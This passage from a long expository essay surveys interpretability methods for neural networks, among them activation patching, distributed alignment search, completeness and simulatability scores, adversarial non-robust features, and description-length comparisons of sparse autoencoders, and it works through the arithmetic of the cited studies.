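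Menon and colleagues then held the feature at its maximum value, at zero and at the negative of its maximum while the model completed unfinished sequences. If the model used this feature to keep count, it should have stopped too early or too late. In the published examples, the sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model produced exactly that many at every setting. In a grammar of simple English sentences, they found a feature that fired only on adjectives. Changing its value had essentially no effect on the proportion of adjectives in the output or how often the output was grammatical.

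The model may still have been counting. Its output was valid more than 99% of the time, and Menon and colleagues note that generating these expressions without a counter would be convoluted. The model may have stored its count elsewhere, or stored several copies, so that changing one had no effect. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

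Joshi and colleagues also limit what researchers can conclude from a successful intervention. If changing some activations makes a model refuse more, researchers can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. Researchers need a more demanding kind of intervention to support claims about what a structure computes.

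### Interchange interventions

In an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the value of some structure. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, but replaces the structure's value with the recorded one. A correct explanation of what the structure holds should predict the new output. Unlike steering, this method guarantees that the inserted value is one the network produces.

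The hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to study relational reasoning in children and animals, is a good example. The input is two pairs of items. The correct answer is "yes" if the items are equal in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm computes *E*₁ (are the first two items equal?) and *E*₂ (are the last two equal?), and then compares them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small hand-built network for this task. Suppose each item is 0 or 1. The first layer has four units:

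*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)  and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and  *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

If the first two items are equal, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. The same goes for *h*₃ and *h*₄ and the last two items. Writing *a* for *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *b* for *h*₃ + *h*₄, the remaining layers compute

*y* = max(0, |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*))

and the network answers "yes" if *y* is 0 and "no" if it is positive. (The paper prints the 0.99 weights as positive, but the network only works if they are negative, as here.)

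The explanation under test is that *h*₁ and *h*₂ together hold *E*₁. The test is to copy *h*₁ and *h*₂ from a run on the source input (1, 0, 0, 0) into a run on the base input (1, 1, 0, 1).

| Run | *h*₁, *h*₂ | *h*₃, *h*₄ | *y* | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with *h*₁, *h*₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

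In the base run, *E*₁ is "equal" and *E*₂ is "different". The swap should change *E*₁ to "different" and leave *E*₂ alone. The algorithm therefore predicts that the answer will change to "yes", and it does. Neither input gives "yes" by itself, so the swap did not just copy the source's answer. Someone who thought that *h*₁ and *h*₂ stored the first item would have predicted no change, because the first item is 1 in both inputs.

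*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesized algorithm. Because the score is an average, it can be high even when the explanation fails on a group of inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) instead examines which pairs of inputs can be interchanged.

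### Finding the right variables

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as this one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂", where each input is 0 (false) or 1 (true). It has two hidden units,

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂  and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

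and answers "true" if their sum is more than 1.8. Suppose a researcher guesses that *h*₁ holds the first input, and copies it from a run on 1, 1 into a run on 0, 1. The answer should become "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false".

The guess fails because the network has rotated its inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of the two. If the researcher rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are *x*₁ and *x*₂. Copying the first of these and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer is "true". Here the rotation is the *alignment map*, the function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed explanation.

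For larger networks, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to look for a rotation under which swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. They trained a network on hierarchical equality and found a rotation with an interchange accuracy of 100%.

They also got 100% on a second task, in which a language model had to judge whether one sentence entailed another that differed by a single word. The algorithm they tested had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But further analysis showed that they could break the structure down into the identities of the two words. Despite the perfect score, the model was apparently storing the words rather than the relation between them. Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem using the term *equivalence class*, the set of explanations that we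 can't distinguish with the available evidence. A test can rule out some explanations in this set and still leave more than one.

Interchange tests also require the researcher to know more than ablation does. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that distributed alignment search and three of its successors all take their training target from an executable algorithm. The algorithm's variables don't need names, but someone must be able to write down how each one depends on the input and how the output depends on it. A team that knows only that a certain structure matters can ablate it, but can't predict the result of a swap.

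### Any algorithm can fit any network

Nothing in the idea of an interchange test requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any map that works layer by layer and can be reversed. They proved that for any algorithm and any network meeting five assumptions, some map makes the algorithm pass every interchange test. The assumptions are:

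1. One can list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This holds for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable. They prove that, if we ignore rounding, the second almost surely holds for transformers, the usual architecture for language models, before training starts. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

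The second and third assumptions suggest how such a map can pass an intervention test by doing the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Because no two inputs share an activation, each activation identifies its input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm. The map can use these values to compute the algorithm's answer after a swap. Some activation makes the network give that answer, so the map inserts it. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

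Proving that a map exists does not mean that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one by training a reversible neural network. In their main language task, a text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. The models came from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and had between 31 million and 410 million parameters.

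This map reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models could not do the task and so violated the theorem's fifth assumption. On the hierarchical equality task, the most complex maps scored over 80% on random networks.

Interchange accuracy is therefore very weak evidence for an explanation unless someone limits which maps are allowed. Researchers are less likely to notice an error when no human holds the concept, because they have no independent sense of how the variable should behave.

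Philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts the argument that a rock implements every program, since one can pair the changing positions of its atoms with the successive states of any computation. The natural reply is that in a real implementation, a different input would also have changed the states in the appropriate way. Hilary Putnam argued that even this counterfactual requirement doesn't help if one can define the rock's states however one likes. Interchange tests are a strict version of the requirement, and the theorem shows that they don't help either if the definitions are arbitrary enough.

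### Limiting the map

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues' results give this some support. The largest of their Pythia models began to learn the names task around training step 3,000. A complex map scored nearly 100% before and throughout training, whereas a linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. So the linear test could be used to distinguish a model that did the task from one that didn't. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter, allowing only linear maps that cannot lengthen an activation.

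But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. A restriction to linear maps is harder to defend for foreign concepts, because the evidence for linear encoding comes mostly from familiar concepts, which researchers often looked for with linear methods.

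Another option is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with *probes*, small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, and according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled how to weigh accuracy against complexity. A more modest version is to fit the same kind of map to a randomly initialised copy of the network and count only the improvement over that. On the names task, the complex map does just as well on the random copy, so only the linear map's score is informative. This control can be run without knowing what the variable means, and it seems like the minimum that anyone reporting an interchange accuracy should do.

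A third reply is to require that the map generalise. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new examples of the same kind as the training examples, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map that matched the model's own variable for the order of the names should have worked for any names. Testing for this problem therefore requires inputs that differ in kind from the training examples.

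Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply on generalisation. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, and we think she does it by comparing two judgements of sameness, we should expect her to solve it with arrows too. They cite experiments in which locating a variable with linear maps helped researchers predict how language models would handle changed versions of a task. They are still inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map works, because such a map gives control over the network, but they deny that every such implementation explains something.

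Their example is a circuit that computes *E*₁ but never *E*₂, and computes the final answer in a single step from all four items. An analyst can still define *E*₂ as "equal" when *E*₁ and the final answer are both positive or both negative, and the circuit then matches the natural algorithm exactly. But to change *E*₁ while leaving *E*₂ alone, the analyst has to replace the rule that computes the final answer instead of just overwriting a value.

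Geiger, Harding and Icard are also reassured by how hard such maps are to find, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. Sutter and colleagues tried three algorithms on the equality task, and this was true of only one of them, for which every map stayed near 50%. For the other two, the non-linear maps were nearly perfect.

A result from Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning*, makes the idea of a gerrymandered map more exact. They start from a representation divided into blocks, one for each concept, and ask which changes of description keep that arrangement intact. Suppose there are two binary variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and someone replaces *x*₁ with a variable *y*₁ for whether the two differ. Setting *x*₁ to 0 now means copying *x*₂ into *y*₁, so an operation that used to set a fixed value depends on another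 block. They prove that the only changes guaranteed to avoid this, for every explanation built on the blocks, are those that re-encode values within a block or move coordinates around. The circuit that never computes *E*₂ fails this standard because the analyst has to mix two variables to define it.

The criterion needs no human label, which makes it attractive for foreign concepts, but it does not tell researchers which blocks to start from. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also acknowledges a weakness in its own metric. It recommends using separate groups of variables for separate concepts, penalising maps that assume away causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once, but says these measures only reduce the problem.

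Requiring the explanation to generalise is probably the best of these replies, but the requirement is harder to apply to a foreign concept. A researcher can test the equality explanation on arrows because she knows what it means for two arrows to be equal. If she lacked the concept, she could not construct new cases of it. She could still record her predictions of what the network will do after a given swap, across many unfamiliar kinds of input, and then check how often she is right.

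## The view that predicting the model's behaviour is enough

A researcher can check a prediction about a model's behaviour without understanding the concepts behind it. Some people think this is the only test an explanation needs to pass. They argue that if an explanation lets a reader or a program predict what the model will do on new inputs, it has captured what matters, because anything it leaves out makes no difference to the model's behaviour.

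*Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on language models' explanations of themselves, gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The policy is foolish, but an auditor with an accurate explanation of it can predict that the model will refuse a question about bath bombs and answer one about nerve gas. An explanation in unfamiliar terms, such as "The model refuses whenever structure 907 is above 0.6", would be just as useful to a program that can measure structure 907.

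Predictive success has two main measures. A *completeness score* measures whether the values of a set of concepts contain enough information to recover the model's outputs. *Simulatability* measures how much an explanation helps a person or machine predict those outputs.

### Completeness scores

Completeness scores come from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat each concept as a direction in the activations of one layer and proceed in three steps:

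1. For each input, measure how far the activation points along each concept's direction, and set small values to zero.
2. Train a small extra network to turn these concept values back into an activation.
3. Feed the rebuilt activation into the rest of the original model, and record how often the model gives the right label.

The score compares this accuracy with the model's normal accuracy:

completeness = (accuracy through the concepts − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

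A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they preserve all of the model's accuracy. For a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, four concepts scored 0.97. This implies that the classifier was still right about 89% of the time when given only the values of those four concepts for each stretch of ten words.

No human takes part in calculating the score, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the concepts. Yeh and colleagues did want concepts that people could understand, so they favoured concepts whose closest examples resembled one another, and they tested the results on 20 people. They also point out that if a set of concepts scores highly but makes no sense to people, the model may be relying on something that is hard to explain.

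A low score can also show that a concept is missing. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of its ten concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows only nine of the concepts can do no better than guess, so the nine score 0, and adding the tenth raises the score to 1. If people had names for only nine of these concepts, the low score would show that their set was incomplete. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users respond to a low score by labelling more concepts, but this works only if they hold the missing concept.

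One weakness of the score as a test of explanations is that it counts matches with the true labels, not with the model's own answers. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can make their errors on entirely different inputs, and would then disagree on 20% of all inputs. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) treats the score as a measure of how well one can decode the model's own answer, which is better suited to testing explanations. With a single concept that is either present or absent, the best decoder gives the model's more common answer for inputs with the concept and its more common answer for inputs without it. Suppose the concept is present in 40% of inputs, and the model answers "yes" to 90% of those and to 20% of the rest. The decoder then answers "yes" when the concept is present and "no" when it is absent, and matches the model 0.4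 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 84% of the time.

More seriously, a direction that merely stores the model's final answer would get a perfect completeness score but explain nothing about how the model reached that answer. The extra network in step 2 can also compute part of the answer itself, as a flexible alignment map can. A high completeness score is therefore better evidence that a set of concepts leaves little out than that it divides the model's computation correctly.

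### Simulatability

A completeness score uses whatever predictor works best. Simulatability depends on a particular predictor, the *simulator*, and researchers first measured it with people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures it with two trained models, one that receives explanations and one that does not:

simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without

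Accuracy here means how often the simulator's prediction matches the output of the model under study. If a simulator matches 80% of the outputs with explanations and 74% without, the explanations raise accuracy by six percentage points.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes two forms of the test. In *forward simulation*, the simulator receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, it receives an input, the output and an explanation, and predicts the model's output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is usually more informative, because an explanation of one case can easily reveal the output for that case.

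The companion paper *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a human or a language model, rather than any program. So a completeness score never needs a human, and simulatability needs one only if the researcher chooses a person as the predictor. Testing whether people can predict the concept itself after instruction is different, as is testing whether a program can rebuild activations from a written description.

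### Image patterns that predict but that nobody can see

The standard early evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee recognition comes from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) recounts a well-known case in which a change too small for people to notice led a classifier to label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

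An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these alterations change patterns that people cannot see but that do help to predict what is in ordinary pictures. They call these patterns *non-robust features*, where a "feature" is any number computed from an image. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) over images *x* is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if someone can make that average negative by altering each image within a small limit.

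They tested the idea as follows:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, pick a class at random and alter the image imperceptibly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered image with that class. To a person, most of the new labels are simply wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog.
4. Train a new classifier only on these images, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

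They also ran a harder version in which the new label depended on the original class, so every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". A classifier that learned from what people can see would call ordinary dogs cats. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images from two photograph collections.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
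| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would score 10%. Even in the harder version, the new classifier scored far higher, although everything visible in its training images would lead it to the wrong answer. The information it used may have come from the first classifier, which guided the alterations, but only through patterns that people cannot see.

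Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as models rely on such patterns, we should not expect explanations to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This is a strong argument against the recognition test. A person who looked at the altered images would find no pattern worth naming, and so miss information that is enough to classify most ordinary photographs in both collections.

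### Whether the patterns are artefacts

Buckner accepts that the patterns are predictive, but argues that a pattern that isn't noise may still be an *artefact*, which the instrument helps to create. A lens flare in a photograph helps locate the light source, but nobody standing in the scene would see the flare there. When Buckner cycled through a particular forest in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shimmer that spreads across the field of vision. During his time in Germany, the aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

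He also warns against dismissing a pattern just because people cannot see it. Many animals have a fourth kind of colour receptor, and a bird with one may see real and striking contrasts in plumage that looks drab to us.

Buckner proposes intervention as one way to tell the two apart. Treating the aura with medication would change nothing about the forest. But suppose a network predicts how proteins fold by using an inscrutable pattern spread along the whole chain. If scientists could produce a chosen fold by changing that pattern, this would be strong evidence that the pattern was not a mere artefact.

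Buckner mainly asks whether science should rely on such patterns to learn about the world, which is a different task from explaining a model. If Buckner had turned left whenever the aura came on, a correct explanation of his route would have to mention the aura. Likewise, an artefact that a classifier relies on belongs in a correct explanation of the classifier. His question still matters for the further claim that the pattern tracks something in the world, such as a property of cats.

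Later work casts doubt on whether the patterns are all one kind of thing. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built image sets that kept only non-robust features, then trained networks on them with labels and with three methods that learn from images alone. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached on ordinary images. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the ratio was 0.645 for training with labels, but 0.134 or lower for the worst of the other methods. For robust features, the ratio never fell below 0.672. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts tied to one way of training. This supports Buckner's suspicion, but a network trained with labels may still depend on these features.

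Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer an explanation that would make the patterns less foreign. In superposition, the directions of different features overlap, so changing one feature also changes its neighbours a little. If 50 features each overlap with the "gibbon" direction by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1, "gibbon" rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although no single change is noticeable. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of such training, using an indirect measure of superposition. On this account, the second classifier in the mislabelling experiment learned from jumbled combinations of ordinary, useful features, so the invisible pattern need not be a separate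 concept.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used similar artificial networks, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Training against attacks made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones. This fits the distinction between robust and non-robust features, but only in a setting where Elimadi decided in advance which were which. Other work suggests that attacks exploit a mixture of things. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates non-robust features that are entangled with meaningful ones from those that are quirks of the dataset, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds attacks that exploit flaws in one particular network and use no predictive pattern. So Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can generalise from patterns people cannot see, but not that any of these patterns is a concept people could never acquire.

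### Simulators that succeed without the explanation

Even when a simulator predicts well, the explanation may not be the reason. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this with classifiers for six collections of text, including news stories, film reviews and short biographies. The simulator was a language model. Depending on the condition, it saw only the task and the class names, those plus 20 texts with the classifier's answers, or all of these plus explanations. It then predicted the classifier's answers on 20 further texts. The explanations listed relevant concepts, marked influential words or gave reasons in prose.

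The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. With only the task and the class names, simulators still scored above 0.7 on several collections. (The score here is the plain rate of agreement with the classifier, without subtracting a baseline.)

Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 texts correctly. A simulator that always gives the true label agrees with the classifier on only those 50, so it scores 0.5. A simulator that scores 0.7 agrees with the classifier on 70 texts. The classifier got at most 50 of those right, so the simulator must have reproduced at least 20 of its 50 errors, or 40%, without any information about the classifier. Presumably the same texts mislead both of them, such as a surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's.

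Explanations added little to the scores of three of the four simulators. Lists of concepts generally raised those scores by one to three percentage points, and prose reasons gave no reliable gain. For the fourth and weakest simulator, explanations mostly lowered scores. The quality of the concepts sometimes made no difference. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods had the same average score of 0.712, although the main concept for "dentist" was described with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth" in one, and a concept described as "Scholarship" and "Professor" counted against "dentist" in the other.

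On one collection of film reviews, simulators that knew only the class names identified the true sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier's answers only about half the time, because they were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier. Poché and colleagues suspect this happens more widely, though they say their results do not prove that simulators ignore explanations. Explicitly telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally made its scores worse.

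One remedy is to hide the class names behind labels such as "Class 0", so that the simulator has to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation, whose only "concept" for each class was the name of the class. It revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier worked. With the names hidden, this explanation scored 0.022 higher than the best real method of finding concepts and 0.138 higher than no explanation. With the names visible, it scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation.

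These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger ones might use explanations better, but they would probably also be better at solving the task directly. Poché and colleagues recommend using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, including more of the classifier's errors, trying several simulators and always running a baseline that leaks the labels.

For a foreign concept, a raw score of 0.7 is almost no evidence for the explanation, since the simulator could have reached it without using the concept. A useful extra control, which doesn't require knowing what the concept means, would be to shuffle the concept's values among the inputs and leave the rest of the explanation unchanged. If the score doesn't fall, the concept wasn't improving the predictions.

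### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An explanation that passes these controls may still describe the wrong mechanism because, as Barez and colleagues note, two networks can give the same outputs by different internal algorithms. They are concerned with the simpler stand-in models that researchers often study in place of the original. Finding no mechanism for deception in the stand-in does not show that the original has none.

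The "bomb" explanation shows how familiar inputs can hide such an error. Suppose the model refuses any request it classes as dangerous, and in the test data nearly all dangerous requests mention bombs and harmless ones don't. The explanation will then predict almost every refusal. Testing it on held-back data guards against an explanation that merely fits the examples its author saw, but it doesn't help here, because the word and the danger go together in that data too. Questions about bath bombs and nerve gas can reveal the error, because the first mention bombs but are harmless and the second are dangerous without mentioning bombs.

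Buckner connects non-robust features to an older version of this problem, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both descriptions equally well, but the descriptions imply different colours after that time. Examining more emeralds before then would not help to decide between them.

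Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's *accuracy*, how well it fits the data it was built on, from its *fruitfulness*, how well it does on later data. The later data may come from the same source or a different one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare testing on a different source to a scientist's search for observations that might refute a theory and that nobody would have thought to make without it. Passing such a test is much better evidence for the explanation than success on more data from the same source.

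*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared language models with simplified versions that, for example, kept only the most important dimensions of some internal representations. The simplified versions behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of input but diverged from them on unfamiliar ones, including code in programming languages that the models had not seen in training. The original often generalised better, so someone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated what the model could do.

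Even when people lack the concept and so cannot construct inputs that distinguish two candidate explanations, a program can search for inputs on which the explanations predict different outputs, then run the model to see which prediction is right. If the explanations predict the same output for every input, testing outputs alone cannot distinguish them, so researchers have to compare what each predicts will happen when they change the model's internal states.

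## The view that the best explanation is the shortest

Two explanations can make the same predictions but differ greatly in length. A table of a model's output for every input it has received fits those outputs perfectly, but a one-page rule that gives the same outputs is plainly a better explanation. Some researchers apply the same standard to concepts. They hold that a concept is worth positing if it makes a full account of the data shorter, even when that account has to include the concept's definition. A program can measure this length without anyone recognising the concept, so a familiar concept seems to have no advantage over an unfamiliar one.

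### Two-part codes

The view rests on the *minimum description length principle*, which treats learning from data as a compression problem. A sender has to transmit some data to a receiver, and may begin by sending a model of the data. The total cost is

*L*(data) = *L*(model) + *L*(data | model)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the model, and the second is the number needed to fill in what the model doesn't specify. This kind of scheme is called a *two-part code*.

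Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Sending them at one bit per toss takes 1,000 bits. An efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an outcome of probability *p*. If the sender first uses 10 bits to state the bias, each head takes 0.15 bits and each tail 3.3 bits, for a total of about 480 bits including the first 10. A "model" that listed every toss would leave no data to send, but the model itself would take 1,000 bits.

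*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the principle as a formal version of Occam's razor and a practical approximation to *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies it to explanations of networks, treating what the network does as the data. The first term measures how complex the explanation is, and the second measures how many bits it would take to correct the explanation's errors. Since researchers can read a network exactly, Gauderis and colleagues prefer to set a limit on the errors and look for the shortest explanation within that limit.

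### Counting bits in GPT-2

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a code of this sort. For each token, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild the activation. If *L*₀ features are active out of a dictionary of *D*, and each strength takes *B* bits, the message needs at most about

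*L*₀ × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

bits, because it takes log₂ *D* bits to say which feature is meant. They compared three ways of sending the activations of one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 768 numbers per token in each layer. They set *B* at 7.

| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder, 65 of 25,000 features active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
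| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One dictionary entry for each possible 128-token text | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last code because it multiplies 7 by 1,999, but the formula adds them. The autoencoder is still the shortest after the correction, but the raw activations become the longest.

The corrected figure makes the giant dictionary look better than it should because these counts leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore these bits because their number stays fixed as the data grow. That is reasonable for the ordinary autoencoder, whose dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 154 million bits at eight bits each. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token compared with raw activations, so the total savings exceed the size of its dictionary after about 39,000 tokens. The number of entries in the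 giant dictionary is about 600 digits long, and no amount of text would save enough bits to offset sending it.

The autoencoder's saving over raw activations is also less impressive than it looks, because much of it could come from tolerating errors rather than from finding good features. The autoencoder preserves only 93% of the variance, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the other two codes as exact. A standard result in information theory shows that a sender who encodes many tokens together never needs more than about 1,470 bits per token to transmit 768 numbers with that much error, which is close to the autoencoder's 1,405. The autoencoder may still be ahead, since a more efficient code would shorten its messages too.

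### What the shortest dictionary contains

A fair comparison of description lengths holds the reconstruction error fixed. Ayonrinde and colleagues did this with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features, kept those that reconstructed the images equally well, and measured the length of their descriptions in bits. Small dictionaries with many active features contained dots and fragments, while large ones with few active features contained nearly whole digits, much like the training images. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose features were pen strokes that several digits share.

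Nobody had to look at the features to pick this dictionary. But the evidence for the choice is that people recognise strokes as sensible parts of digits, so the experiment supports the method only for concepts people already have. Ayonrinde and colleagues don't think shortness is enough either, and require that people be able to understand features one at a time.

Counting bits can rank explanations differently from counting active features, which autoencoder training usually tries to minimize. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' toy case, the data contain two properties, A and B, that are each present or absent. A dictionary can have one feature for each property, or it can have three features: A alone, B alone, and both together. Splitting them into three always reduces the average number of active features, because one feature is active instead of two when A and B occur together. Whether it also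 reduces the number of bits depends on how often they occur together. If A and B are each present 10% of the time, the two dictionaries need the following numbers of bits.

| How often A and B coincide | Bits, two features | Bits, three features | Active features, two | Active features, three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (as by chance) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 8% | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

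A feature for the combination pays only when A and B go together often.

The same calculation can justify adding a feature that nobody can name, because it doesn't require knowing what the feature means. In the GPT-2 code, each active feature takes 21.6 bits. Suppose two features often fire together in a fixed ratio. Adding a third feature to replace the pair takes 6,144 bits for its 768 numbers, but saves 21.6 bits each time the pair occurs, so the total description becomes shorter once the pair has occurred 285 times.

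The sum depends on what occurs together in the data, and this can hide the concepts that generated the data. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study artificial data in which the true concepts are known. Suppose there are three concepts (French, wine and football) but room for only two dictionary entries. The dictionary could have one entry for wine and one for football, or it could replace the wine entry with one that stands for French and wine at once. They show that the merged entry reconstructs the data better exactly when wine appears with French more often than without it. In a real model, people might easily mistake this combination of two familiar concepts for a concept that humans lack. Their analysis assumes a small dictionary and concepts that do not overlap, so it shows how the error can arise but not how common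 it is.

Two explanations can also tie on length. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) constructed two codes with the same error and number of active features, each of which makes a different property harder to read off. He then trained pairs of autoencoders on GPT-2 with equal dictionary sizes and nearly equal numbers of active features. One autoencoder in each pair was also trained to keep properties readable, and it distorted such readings about 11% less, with no loss in reconstruction. By Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula, the two autoencoders in a pair give descriptions of almost equal length, although the descriptions preserve different information.

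### Describing the weights

Activations are the results of a computation, so a short description of them may capture regularities in the text and miss how the network works. Finding such a description also doesn't show that training produced the structure it describes, since one can fit a dictionary to the activations of a random network too. Some newer methods instead look for a short description of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the computation.

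Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's weights into components that satisfy three conditions. The components add up to the original weights, the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input, and each is as simple as possible. They derive the last two conditions from a description length. For one input, the cost is the sum, over the active components, of

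log₂ *C* + α × rank

Here *C* is the number of components, so log₂ *C* is the number of bits needed to specify which one is active. The *rank* of a component measures how complex it is. A rank-one component reads from a single direction in the activations and writes to a single direction. α is the number of bits allotted to each unit of rank. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors.

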